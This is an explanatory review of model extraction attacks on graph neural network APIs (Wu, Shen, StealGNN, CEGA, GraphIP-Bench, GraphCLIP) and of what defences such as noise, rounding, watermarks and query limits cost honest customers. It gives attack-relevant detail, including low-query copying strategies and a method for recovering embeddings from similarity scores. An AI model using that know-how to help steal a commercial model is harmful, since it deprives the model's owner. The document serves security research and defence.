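# Defending graph learning APIs against model extraction, and what the defences cost legitimate users

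## How a graph learning service works and how it is copied

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Citation records, social networks, payment systems and molecules can all be represented as graphs. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that makes predictions from a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Companies use GNNs to recommend products, detect fraud and predict the properties of molecules. Training a GNN can take a lot of data and computing power, so an owner may keep the model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). Customers send queries and receive predictions, but they do not receive the model itself.

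Hiding the model protects it only in part, because a customer can store the answers and use them to train a second model that behaves much like the first. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. The model behind the API is the target model and the copy is the surrogate. Since 2019 researchers have published extraction attacks on GNNs and defences against them, including noise in the answers, limits on the number of queries, detectors for suspicious customers, and hidden marks that help an owner prove where a copy came from. Honest customers use the same API as thieves, so a defence can easily harm them too, usually by making the answers less accurate.

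The owner of a stolen model can lose more than fees. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GraphIP-Bench*, give the example of a fraud detector, whose copy would show criminals where the line between accepted and rejected payments runs. They also write that cloud providers now offer pretrained GNNs through public endpoints, but they name no provider. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, name Amazon SageMaker and Google Cloud AutoML, but as general marketplaces where owners can license models, not as GNN services. Researchers ran all the experiments below on models they had trained themselves on public datasets, so the results are evidence of what an outsider could do, not of how often anyone has done it.

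### One layer of a GNN

Each node carries a list of numbers, its features. In Cora, a small citation graph that turns up in almost every paper on this subject, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, each feature records whether a certain word occurs in the paper, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. A GNN layer updates every node by collecting the vectors of its neighbours and merging them with the node's own, a procedure known as message passing. In the simplest version of GraphSAGE, a widely used GNN, the merging is an average, which Shen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, write as

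$$h_v^{l} = \text{MEAN}\left(\{h_v^{l-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{l-1} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\right)$$

where $h_v^{l}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$ and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. In practice a layer also multiplies by a matrix of learned weights.

In an example with four papers, A has citation links to B and C, and C also has a link to D. Each paper has two features, which record whether it contains the words "protein" and "market". A is (1, 0) and the other three are (0, 1). After one layer, A's vector is the average of A, B and C, which is (0.33, 0.67). If the learned weights multiply both numbers by 3, A scores 1 for biology and 2 for economics. The softmax function, which raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, turns these scores into probabilities of 27% for biology and 73% for economics. Without its links, A would have scored 3 and 0, or 95% biology,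 so the two citations changed the predicted subject from biology to economics.

A second layer brings in D, although A has no link to it. Leaving the weights aside and averaging twice, A ends at (0.39, 0.61). If D's word changes from "market" to "protein", A ends at (0.5, 0.5). A GNN with two layers therefore draws on everything within two steps of a node. Many of the experiments below use a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which Wu and colleagues write as

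$$f(A, X) = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\text{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right)$$

Here $X$ holds the features, $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the learned weights, and $\hat{A}$ is the table of links, with a link added from each node to itself and the entries then rescaled by the number of links. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Averaging over neighbours works well when linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. Researchers call this tendency homophily and measure it as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. If A is really a biology paper and the other three are economics papers, only the edge from C to D joins two papers of the same class, so homophily is one third. The Cora graph has a homophily of 0.81.

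### What customers send and what they get back

GNN services can perform three kinds of task. In node classification, the model assigns a class to a node, such as a paper's field or an account's risk level. In link prediction, it estimates whether two nodes have, or should have, an edge between them. One common method, described in *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the two nodes' final vectors entry by entry, adds the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. In graph classification, the model labels an entire graph, for instance whether a molecule is toxic. Most research on extraction concerns node classification.

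Services also differ in whose graph customers query. In the transductive setting, customers ask about the same fixed graph that the model was trained on. In the service that Cheng and colleagues model, a customer names a node, receives its predicted class, and can also see the node's direct neighbours and their features. In the inductive setting, customers send graphs that the model has never processed. The service that Shen and colleagues study takes a node together with its surroundings, out to as many steps as the model has layers. The difference matters for defence because the owner of a transductive service can list every possible query and track how much of the graph a customer has covered. An inductive service has to answer queries about any graph, even a meaningless one.

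A hard label, the least an API can return, is only the name of the predicted class ("economics", for paper A). A soft label gives a score for every class (27% and 73%). Some services return the embedding, the vector in which the GNN summarises a node or a graph before the final prediction, so that customers can build their own models on it. Shen and colleagues add a fourth output, a two-dimensional projection made with the plotting method t-SNE, which a service might offer just for plotting the data.

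Less detailed outputs produce somewhat poorer copies, but the loss to the attacker can be modest. Against one target trained on PubMed, a larger citation graph, Shen and colleagues built a surrogate that agreed with the target on 90.6% of test nodes when the API returned embeddings, and on 84.6% when it returned only the map coordinates. Hard labels, which give only the top class, can even help the attacker. In *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, DeFazio and Ramesh (2019) got closer copies by training on hard labels than on the full scores, the opposite of what they had expected. Zhao and colleagues later found mixed results for attacks that use no real data. On Cora, a hard-label attack reached 96.8% agreement at the largest number of queries, against 90.2% for a soft-label one, but the soft-label attack was slightly ahead at the smallest number. Returning only hard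 labels is therefore not a reliable defence on its own.

### Choosing queries, recording answers, training the copy

The attacker begins by choosing inputs to send: nodes of the service's own graph, pieces of some public graph, or graphs made up for the purpose. They record what the API returns for each. Then they train the surrogate on the pairs, exactly as if the answers were true labels. DeFazio and Ramesh use the standard training objective for classifiers, the cross-entropy loss:

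$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{v}\sum_{c} f(v)_c \ln g(v)_c$$

where $f(v)_c$ is the target's probability for class $c$ at node $v$ and $g(v)_c$ is the surrogate's. For paper A, a surrogate that answers 50–50 contributes a loss of 0.69. Matching the target's 27 and 73 brings this down to 0.58, the lowest possible value. Nothing here requires the surrogate to have the target's weights, or even its architecture. It only has to give the same answers.

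To copy an image model, an attacker needs pictures and the API's replies, but a graph API's replies also depend on neighbours the attacker may know nothing about. Wu and colleagues therefore sort attackers by whether they have the features of the nodes they query, edges of the target's graph, and a "shadow" graph, which is a separate graph from the same domain, such as another community in the same social network. Their seven combinations appear below with results on Cora, where the target model classified 81.6% of test nodes correctly.

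| Attack | What the attacker holds | Surrogate gives the true answer (%) | Surrogate agrees with target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Features and edges around the queried nodes | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| 1 | Features only | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| 2 | Edges only | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| 3 | Similar graph only | 80.9 | 79.0 |
| 4 | Similar graph, features and edges | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| 5 | Similar graph and features | 83.2 | 80.7 |
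| 6 | Similar graph and edges | 80.0 | 79.1 |

Attacks 0 to 2 split the data differently from attacks 3 to 6, so the low figure for Attack 4, whose attacker holds everything, does not mean that extra knowledge makes an attack worse.

An attacker who lacks part of the graph data fills it in. In Attack 0, the attacker knows the features of the queried nodes but not of all their neighbours, and estimates the missing ones as a weighted mixture of known features one and two steps away. This relies on neighbours being alike. In Attack 1, the edges are missing, and the attacker uses a separate algorithm to propose links that help the classification. In Attack 2, the features are missing, and the attacker gives each node a unique identifier in their place.

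In Attack 3, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains on the similar graph and that graph's own labels, without using any answers from the target. The resulting model still agrees with the target on 79% of nodes, because two decent models of the same subject will agree most of the time. So on Cora, no defence at the API can be expected to push an attacker with a good similar graph much below 79%.

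### From a patch of nodes to no data at all

In the first extraction attack on a GNN, DeFazio and Ramesh gave the attacker control of a small patch of the target's graph, made up of a node and everything within two steps of it, and told it how often each word occurs in each class. In each round, the attacker rewrote the features in the patch, linked all its nodes to one another, and asked for the new labels. After 70 rounds on the Cora graph, with patches averaging 46 nodes (1.7% of the graph), a surrogate model trained on the results agreed with the target on 77% of nodes, averaged over ten starting points. After 700 rounds from two other starting points, agreement reached 82% and 83%. DeFazio and Ramesh conceded that a provider would find these changes highly suspicious.

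Shen and colleagues objected that earlier attacks required influence over the target's training graph, which few real attackers would have. Their attacker only sends queries to a remote inductive model, using a graph drawn from the same source as the training data but not necessarily overlapping with it. If the edges of that graph are unknown, the attack first guesses them from the features, then corrects the guesses while training the surrogate. Wu and colleagues, who worked in the transductive setting and set out the taxonomy above, left open the case of an attacker with no features, no edges and no similar graph.

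Zhuang, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data*. Their system, StealGNN, trains a generator to produce the features and edges of fake graphs. The target labels these graphs, the surrogate learns to imitate the labels, and the generator learns to produce graphs that the surrogate can still learn from. Training the generator is difficult because the attacker cannot look inside the target to see which change to a graph would be most informative. They tried three ways around this. One estimates the missing information by sending many slightly different queries and comparing the replies. Another uses the surrogate's internals in place of the target's, which becomes more accurate as the surrogate improves. The last trains two surrogates together and steers the generator towards graphs on which they disagree, because at least one of them must then differ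 from the target. All three methods work with hard labels, and for link prediction as well as node classification.

*Dagger* (2026) criticises data-free, generator-based extraction for heavy computation, unstable training, a large number of queries and a high risk of detection. Its own attack uses real nodes, only hard labels, and a budget of 5% of the target's training graph. *Query-Based Model Extraction Attack on GCN* (Syed, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) stays close to Wu's Attack 0 but lets the attacker learn how to fill in the neighbours' missing features, and reports 85 to 90% agreement with the target. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) examines attacks on much larger models pretrained across several domains.

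Homophily is a recurring explanation for why attackers can succeed with partial knowledge. *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* identifies it as the main reason attackers who lack the edges succeed. In the four-paper example, if A's neighbours were all biology papers too, averaging over them would barely change A's answer, so an attacker who ignored the links would lose little.

### Four measures, and why one is not enough

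Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the target give the same answer. For a test set $T$,

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}[g(v) = f(v)]$$

where $f(v)$ and $g(v)$ now stand for the predicted classes and the bracket counts 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true answer. The two come apart in Wu's Attack 5, where the copy was right more often than the original (83.2% against 81.6%) and yet agreed with it on only 80.7% of nodes. Different thieves care about different numbers. Shen and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants a working product, and so needs accuracy, from one who wants to study the target's mistakes in private before attacking it, and so needs fidelity.

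Protected accuracy is the service's accuracy for legitimate users once the defence is on. Utility cost is what those users lose because of the defence. It is mainly the drop in accuracy from the undefended service, in percentage points, but it also includes any loss of usable scores, speed or access.

Here is why a study of a defence needs all four. The numbers are invented.

| Service | Protected accuracy (%) | Utility cost (points) | Surrogate accuracy (%) | Fidelity to the service as it now answers (%) |
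|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80 | 0 | 76 | 90 |
| Defence X: corrupts everyone's answers | 50 | 30 | 48 | 88 |
| Defence Y: corrupts only the attacker's answers | 78 | 2 | 50 | 55 |

Someone who reported only surrogate accuracy would rate X and Y about equally, since both ruin the copy. But X ruins the copy by ruining the service. The surrogate has faithfully learned a bad model, as its fidelity of 88% shows. Y does what an owner wants. Fidelity alone misleads in the other direction, because it makes X look useless against copying when in fact the stolen model is nearly worthless. (So is the one on sale.)

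Fidelity also depends on which model the surrogate is compared with. Under X, the surrogate might agree with the service's corrupted answers 88% of the time but with the original, undefended model only 52% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues test attacks on defended targets, they measure fidelity to the defended version.

A worthless copy can still score above zero on fidelity. In one of their experiments, a data-free attack collapsed and produced surrogates that gave every node the same class. These surrogates still averaged 28% fidelity because the target chose that class for about 28% of nodes.

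### GraphIP-Bench: how well extraction works against an undefended target

Until recently, every group measured extraction with its own data splits, query budgets and assumptions about what the API returns. Zhao and colleagues tested twelve attacks and twelve defences under one protocol. Six of the attacks are versions of those by Wu and colleagues, one is DeFazio and Ramesh's, and three are data-free attacks based on the work of Zhuang and colleagues. The other two are CEGA, which picks its queries by how central a node is in the graph and how uncertain its class is, and Realistic, which reconstructs missing edges with an extra model. The defences are four watermarks, an integrity check that uses a fingerprint of the model's answers, noise at two strengths, two kinds of rounding, and three methods that react to suspicious queries.

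The protocol covers three GNN architectures: GCN, GraphSAGE, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The default target is a small GCN with 16 hidden units. The ten graphs vary widely in size and homophily, and so does the target's accuracy on them before anyone attacks or defends it:

| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Homophily | Accuracy of the undefended GCN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
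| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 0.81 | 79.4 ± 0.5 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 6 | 0.74 | 67.8 ± 1.1 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.80 | 78.0 ± 0.6 |
| Computers | 13,752 | 10 | 0.78 | 44.6 ± 22.4 |
| Photo | 7,650 | 8 | 0.83 | 90.1 ± 4.8 |
| CoauthorCS | 18,333 | 15 | 0.81 | 87.4 ± 0.3 |
| CoauthorPhysics | 34,493 | 5 | 0.93 | 89.3 ± 0.4 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 169,343 | 40 | 0.70 | 37.7 ± 3.2 |
| RomanEmpire | 22,662 | 18 | 0.29 | 42.8 ± 0.2 |
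| AmazonRatings | 24,492 | 5 | 0.45 | 41.7 ± 0.3 |

Zhao and colleagues ran each attack at five query budgets, expressed as multipliers from 0.05 to 1.00. On Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, these come to 687, 1,375, 3,438, 6,876 and 13,752 distinct queries, the last being every node in the graph. (The paper once describes the multiplier as a fraction of the test set, which does not fit these counts.) They also varied whether the attacker had real features, real edges, both or neither, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

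At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs. On Cora, CEGA's fidelity rose from 78.4% at the smallest budget to 91.5% at the 0.25 multiplier, but quadrupling the queries after that added only two more points. Most attacks finished within minutes on a single graphics processor. Giving the surrogate a different architecture from the target lowered fidelity but did not stop extraction. DeFazio and Ramesh's method, the oldest, stayed below 70% on Cora at every budget.

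Having only part of the data hardly weakened the attacks. One of Wu's attacks averaged 83.9% fidelity over seven graphs with both features and edges, 84.3% with features only and 84.0% with edges only, but 20.2% with neither. The best data-free attack averaged 89.7%, higher than any attack that used real data. Keeping the training graph secret therefore gives an owner little protection if outsiders can query the model freely with graphs of their own making.

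On OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph with 40 subject classes, the best attacks reached only about 75 to 82% at the 0.25 multiplier. On RomanEmpire, where only 29% of edges join nodes of the same class, the best attacks using real data reached 77%, and DeFazio and Ramesh's attack dropped to 22%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that low homophily makes a GNN harder to steal. AmazonRatings fits this pattern less well, since the best attacks reached 93% or more even though its homophily is only 0.45. They attribute this to its classes being ratings from 1 to 5, so a neighbour in a different class often has a similar rating. The number of classes may matter as much, since AmazonRatings has 5 and RomanEmpire has 18, and ten graphs are too few to separate the two effects.

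Absolute fidelity figures also depend on the protocol. For the six attacks taken from Wu and colleagues, the benchmark's results on Cora are 3 to 14 points higher than the originals, so a defence's five-point reduction in fidelity in one paper cannot be compared directly with an attack figure from another.

Results on the Computers graph need the most caution. The undefended target there classified 44.6% of test nodes correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points across three seeds, so some training runs produced far worse models than others. A wider GCN in a different software library reached 75.2% with a deviation of 0.7, so the graph itself is not the problem. A surrogate that agrees with the default target on Computers has copied a model that is wrong more often than right, and a protected accuracy of 40% or 50% could be due to the defence or the random seed. Zhao and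 colleagues also chose this graph for their main summary of attacks on defended targets.

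## Protecting services that return embeddings

Services that return embeddings are harder to protect than those that return a class or class scores, because each answer carries more information and customers need that information. A hard label on Cora picks one of seven classes, which is less than three bits, while the embeddings in the experiments by Shen and colleagues had 64, 128 or 256 numbers per node. The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues covers services that return a class or a score for each class, and its noise and rounding defences alter only those answers.

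Embeddings distinguish nodes that share a label. Two papers may both be labelled economics, one about wages and the other about vaccine prices, but the vaccine paper's embedding probably lies nearer to those of the biology papers. Training a surrogate on embeddings moves its vector for every queried node towards the vector that the API returned, so the surrogate learns each node's position, whereas a surrogate trained on labels learns only which side of a boundary each node falls on.

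Honest customers also need the detail in embeddings. A bank could buy embeddings of accounts and use its own fraud records to train a small classifier on them, with categories that the provider's model lacks. Shen and colleagues list other uses, such as adapting a pretrained model to a new task and splitting a model between the customer's machine and the cloud. According to *CITED* (2026), a paper on proving ownership of GNNs, owners may offer several kinds of output because their clients' needs differ. An honest customer behaves much like a thief, since both send nodes, store the vectors and train a model on them.

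If the target is an ordinary GNN built for one task, embeddings help an attacker only slightly more than class scores do. Shen and colleagues compared the two on six graphs, with GraphSAGE as both target and surrogate and 30% of the nodes as queries. Fidelity with embeddings ranged from 0.4 points lower than with class scores to 2.5 points higher. The attacker benefits mainly because a copied encoder can also serve tasks that the provider never offered, whereas a surrogate trained on class scores learns only the provider's classes.

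### Extraction from graph foundation models

Scope matters most for graph foundation models, large encoders pretrained on many graphs and meant for many tasks. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* attacks a public model of this kind, GraphCLIP. Its graph encoder, which has 128 million parameters, turns a node and its surroundings into a vector. A separate text encoder turns a sentence such as "a paper about deep learning" into a vector in the same space. To classify a node, the model compares the node's vector with one sentence vector per class and picks the most similar, so it can classify nodes in graphs it never trained on.

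The team assumed that the API returns the graph encoder's embeddings. The attacker has neither the encoder's weights nor the private text summaries used to train it, but does have public graphs to query with, and the text encoder, which is an open language model. With $f$ and $g$ now standing for the embeddings of the target and the surrogate, the surrogate trains on one objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert g(v_i) - f(v_i) \rVert_2^2$$

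The team also proved that matching the vectors carries over to new nodes. The proof assumes that every new node lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of some queried node in both models' embeddings, and that the two models' vectors for each queried node are also within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Going from the surrogate's vector for a new node to the target's by way of the queried node then takes three steps, each shorter than $\varepsilon$, so the two vectors are less than $3\varepsilon$ apart. Sentence vectors have length 1, so any two of them are at most 2 apart. If the surrogate picks a different class from the target, it therefore scores its own choice less than $6\varepsilon$ above the target's choice. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the two models can disagree only on nodes where the surrogate's scores for those classes nearly tie.

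The experiments varied what the attacker could query with. The table gives averages for one surrogate, a three-layer GAT with 2.9 million parameters.

| Queries available to the attacker | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy compared with the target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five graphs from the target's training, no limit | 83.0 | −0.4 |
| Training graphs from one field only, tested in that field | 81 to 93 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
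| 1,000 queries from OGBN-Arxiv | 82.9 | −0.7 |
| 100 queries from OGBN-Arxiv | 73.2 | −5.1 |
| Training graphs with the features of only 1 to 10% of nodes known | 84.2 | −0.8 |
| Three public graphs that the target never trained on | 78.6 | −2.1 |

The two rows with limited queries are averages over three graphs, and the rows without a limit on queries or field cover seven. In a sixth variant, the attacker wanted a copy for only one graph, and 100 queries from that graph produced a surrogate about as accurate as the target. Fidelity also depended on which graph the queries came from. It fell to 64% with 1,000 queries from PubMed instead of OGBN-Arxiv, although the target had trained on PubMed too.

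Training GraphCLIP took 56 hours on a GPU. Training a surrogate took two to five minutes, or 0.05% to 0.15% of that time, not counting the queries. The paper reports that the GAT surrogate lost 0.15 points of accuracy on average, but the paper's results for the seven graphs average 0.4 points, which is still very little. However, the surrogate disagreed with GraphCLIP on about one node in six, and GraphCLIP classified only 62% of the test nodes correctly. A buyer could use either model with about equal success, but the surrogate would be less reliable for a thief who wanted to study GraphCLIP's particular mistakes.

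GraphCLIP is a public model that the team ran itself. The evidence for an attack on a paid embedding service comes from research on image encoders. In *StolenEncoder* (2022), Liu, Jia and colleagues bought 5,000 embeddings from Clarifai for $16 and trained a copy of its encoder. Across four image tasks, classifiers built on the copy were 95% to 102% as accurate as those built on Clarifai's own embeddings.

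### Fixed noise

An owner can add random noise of a fixed strength to every embedding. Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2026) tested this in *ADAGE* as a baseline for their own defence, which varies the noise by user. They used a GAT as the target model and the ACM graph, which has 3,025 papers in three classes and links papers that share an author.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Surrogate accuracy (%) | Accuracy for legitimate users (%) |
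|---|---|---|
| No noise | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| 0.05 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| 5 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

The weak noise lowered accuracy by about one point for both legitimate users and the copied model. The strong noise brought both close to the 33% that random guessing would achieve with three classes. Three other architectures showed the same pattern, and neither noise level ruined the copy without also harming users' accuracy on any of them.

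Xu and colleagues say this experiment used embeddings, but the rows for the undefended surrogate and for their own defence are identical, in all four architectures, to the figures they report elsewhere for a service that returns class probabilities. In their embedding setting, the undefended GAT surrogate scored 87.3%, not the 88.5% reported here. Either the whole experiment used class probabilities, or the rows come from two different settings. The comparison between surrogate and users at each noise level is probably still valid, since those rows seem to belong to one experiment, but it is weaker evidence about embeddings in particular. The two noise levels are also a hundredfold apart, so we can infer little about the levels between them.

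Shen and colleagues had earlier added Gaussian noise to real embeddings, also on the ACM graph, and found that the surrogate's accuracy hardly changed as the noise grew. They had no solid evidence that random noise would stop their attack, and they did not report how it affected users. Their results may differ from those of Xu and colleagues partly because their attacker queried about 900 nodes, against 226 in Xu and colleagues' main experiments on this graph. The scale of the embeddings may also explain part of the difference, because noise with a standard deviation of 5 is very large relative to entries near 1 but modest relative to entries near 50.

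Noise probably hurts customers at least as much as attackers, because random noise averages out over many training examples. If a surrogate learns from 100 similar nodes, the noise in their average is a tenth of the noise in each. A customer who wants to classify one new account gets a single noisy vector and has nothing to average. Once trained, the surrogate also produces clean vectors, while the customer keeps receiving noisy ones. Tests on image encoders in *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) are consistent with this, since noise reduced the original encoder's usefulness more than it hindered the theft.

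Noise too weak to prevent model extraction can still make embeddings less useful to legitimate users. In *Finding MNEMON* (2022), a paper on recovering a graph's edges from its embeddings, moderate noise on GCN embeddings of Cora cut the precision of users' link prediction from 0.881 to 0.761. The noise was meant to protect the graph's privacy, not the model.

### Truncating, rounding and projecting

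The paper describing the attack on GraphCLIP proposes several defences but tests none of them. One is to add small random noise. Another is to return less of each embedding, by truncating it or projecting it into fewer dimensions. This harms customers whose tasks depend on the discarded part, and the provider cannot easily know which part that is, because the customers choose the tasks.

The most direct comparison of how defences affect customers and thieves again comes from work on images. Liu and colleagues altered 512-number embeddings in several ways. They measured accuracy at recognising traffic signs for customers who used the altered embeddings and for classifiers built on a thief's surrogate model trained on them.

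| What the API returns | Customers' accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full embedding | 75.0 | 74.6 |
| The 50 largest numbers, the rest set to zero | 67.9 | 72.7 |
| The 10 largest numbers, the rest set to zero | 48.7 | 63.4 |
| All numbers, rounded to two decimals | 74.6 | 75.7 |
| All numbers, rounded to one decimal | 66.3 | 75.1 |

Every setting strong enough to matter hurt customers more than the attacker. Liu and colleagues also tested perturbations designed to mislead the training of the attacker's surrogate model. At the strongest setting, performance fell to 49.6% for customers and 42.7% for the surrogate, so the attacker lost more, but only once the service had become nearly useless. They also assumed that the provider knew the attacker's training settings, which favours the defence.

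*Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tests truncation against attackers who use a model's outputs to infer facts about groups in its training data. Removing 10% of a GCN's embedding made one such attack no better than guessing, and removing 30% did the same to another. These results do not carry over to extraction, where the attacker wants to copy the model's general behaviour and can learn it from whatever part of the vector remains.

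Projection has better evidence, because Shen and colleagues studied an extreme case of it, two-dimensional t-SNE maps. With GraphSAGE as both target and surrogate, returning maps instead of embeddings lowered the surrogate's fidelity by 21 points on CiteSeer but by only half a point on ACM. In experiments by Xu and colleagues with a GAT on ACM, the surrogate scored 87.3% with either output when there was no other defence. Legitimate users who worked within one part of the graph scored 89.5% with embeddings and 88.6% with maps. Two numbers per node were therefore enough for both attackers and legitimate users on ACM, which has three classes. Shen and colleagues did not measure how much legitimate users would have lost on CiteSeer.

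### Returning only similarity scores

A service like GraphCLIP could withhold its embeddings and return only the similarity between a node and each class sentence. This would not affect customers who only want a classification, but customers who train their own models need a general-purpose vector, which a few scores against fixed sentences cannot replace. The team left extraction from similarity scores to future work, so neither the protection nor the harm to customers has been measured on a graph foundation model. The closest evidence is the result on ordinary GNNs above, where copies made from class scores were almost as faithful as copies made from embeddings. This suggests similarity scores would still let an attacker copy the classification service, but would make the general encoder harder to copy.

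Returning only scores does not protect an embedding if customers can submit any sentence and receive exact scores. Suppose that a node's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and a customer asks about two sentences whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The API returns the dot products, 0.6 and 0.96. The text encoder is public, so the customer can compute both sentence vectors. The first score is the embedding's first number, and solving $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6y = 0.96$ gives the second, $y = 0.8$. Recovering an embedding with $d$ numbers takes $d$ sentences with linearly independent vectors, so the customer only needs a longer query. To prevent this, the provider would have to fix the list of sentences, cap their number or round the scores. Each of these restricts customers' freedom to define new classes, which is part of what makes a foundation model attractive.

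### Marks and rate limits

The team's other proposals leave most of the embedding intact. One hides a faint pattern in the returned vectors, so that a surrogate trained on them reproduces it and the owner can recognise the theft. Honest customers would lose little if the pattern is faint enough, but the pattern does not prevent copying. Watermarks are also harder to place in embeddings than in labels, as *CITED* explains, because a continuous vector has no fixed answer for the owner to check against.

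The team also suggested strict limits on queries per user and monitoring for unusual patterns. A limit would have to be low, because 100 well-chosen queries gave a fidelity of 73% in the team's own results. Embedding customers can need far more queries. Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $931.60 to train and test their own classifiers through the API in the ordinary way, which comes to about 291,000 queries at the listed price of $3.20 per thousand. The theft took 5,000. In that case, a cap low enough to prevent the theft would also have cut off the ordinary use long before it was finished.

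## Limiting how many queries a user may make

Providers can set a quota, which caps the number of answers an account may receive in total or per month, or a rate limit, which caps the number per minute or per day. They can also charge per query, which sets no cap but makes extraction more expensive for an attacker who needs thousands of answers. None of these methods changes the answers, so customers who stay within the limits lose no accuracy.

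Query limits protect a model only if making a good copy takes many more queries than honest use does. If a thief needs 50,000 answers and the busiest customer needs 5,000, a quota of 10,000 stops the theft and inconveniences nobody. If the busiest customer needs more answers than the thief, any quota that stops the thief also blocks that customer. Rate limits are weaker than quotas because they only delay the thief, who can get 100 answers in ten days from a service that allows ten a day.

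### How fidelity grows with the number of queries

Zhao and colleagues ran one of Wu's attacks, in which the attacker knows the features and edges around the queried nodes, with query budgets ranging from about 2% of a graph's nodes to all of them. The table gives the surrogate's fidelity, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Graph | Homophily | Small budget | Large budget | Every node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
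| Cora | 0.81 | 68.5% (54) | 87.5% (2,031) | 88.7% (2,708) |
| CiteSeer | 0.74 | 60.7% (66) | 82.6% (2,495) | 81.9% (3,327) |
| RomanEmpire | 0.29 | 61.6% (453) | 61.9% (16,996) | 64.7% (22,662) |

On Cora, the first 54 queries brought the surrogate to 68.5% fidelity. The next 1,977 added 19 points, and the last 677 added about one point, less than the variation between random seeds. On the Computers graph, fidelity at 275 queries varied by 33 points between seeds, so those results are weak evidence about query budgets.

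Zhao and colleagues write that no current rate limiter is likely to defeat the 54-query attack, but none of their twelve defences is a rate limiter. The attack's surrogate is also poor, labelling 67.1% of test nodes correctly against 79.4% for the target. On Cora, an attacker who already holds a similar labelled graph can do better without any queries, as Wu and colleagues did when they reached 79% agreement. A cap of 54 queries would therefore lower the query-based attacker's fidelity by about 20 points, but it would also limit an honest customer to 2% of the graph.

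RomanEmpire is the worst case for a quota. Fidelity stayed between 62% and 65% while the number of queries grew fiftyfold, so a cap anywhere in that range would have barely hindered the attacker. Results from Zhao and colleagues with other architectures suggest that the choice of surrogate limited fidelity. With about 5,700 queries, a GraphSAGE surrogate of the same GCN target reached 82.7%, while a GCN surrogate reached 63.1%. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret the flat curve as a ceiling set by the graph's structure.

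### Why a few answers go far

When linked nodes tend to share a class, each answer also gives the attacker information about nodes they never asked about. A paper in Cora has 3.9 links on average, and 81% of links join papers on the same subject, so one paper's label is a good guess for the labels of about four others. On RomanEmpire, guessing that linked nodes share a label would be wrong about 71% of the time.

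The surrogate's averaging over neighbours also helps. If the neighbours belong to one class, the differences between individual papers partly cancel out (the average of five independent values varies less than half as much as a single value). Papers on the same subject end up close together, so a few labels per subject are enough to tell the groups apart. If the neighbours belong to different classes, averaging blends the groups, and extra labels help less.

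Owners also need few labels to train the target. The usual training set for Cora has 140 labelled papers, 20 per class. A thief who collects 140 labels from the API has as many as the owner had, so there is no obvious reason why the copy should need thousands.

### Twenty queries per class

The attacker in *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has a small total query budget and faces a provider who watches for bulk queries. The attacker knows the features and links of a pool of candidate nodes, which is 10% of the graph in most tests. It starts with two random nodes from each class, which assumes some outside knowledge of the classes, and then sends one query at a time.

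Before each query, the attacker ranks the remaining candidate nodes by their centrality in the graph, the current surrogate's uncertainty about their class, and how poorly earlier queries cover similar nodes. Centrality gets the most weight at the start, when the surrogate is too inaccurate to guide the choice. The attack stops at 20 queries per class.

| Graph | Queries | Fidelity, random queries (%) | Fidelity, CEGA (%) | Further gain from querying the whole pool (points) |
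|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoauthorPhysics | 100 | 93.2 | 95.8 | 1.8 |
| Photo | 160 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 0.6 |
| Computers | 200 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 1.7 |
| CoauthorCS | 300 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 1.3 |
| DBLP | 100 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 10.0 |
| Cora-Full | 1,400 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 0.1 |

On the two coauthor graphs and the two product graphs, 100 to 300 queries gave a fidelity of 91% to 96%. Random queries came within three points of that, so even an unsophisticated attacker would achieve most of that fidelity. On CoauthorPhysics, querying the whole pool of about 3,400 nodes instead of 100 would have raised fidelity by less than two points.

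The two citation graphs were harder to copy, for different reasons. On DBLP, which has five classes, a cap of 100 queries would have lowered the attacker's score by ten points compared with querying the whole pool of about 1,800 nodes. On Cora-Full, which has 70 classes, the attacker gained almost nothing from querying more than 1,400 of the pool's roughly 4,900 nodes.

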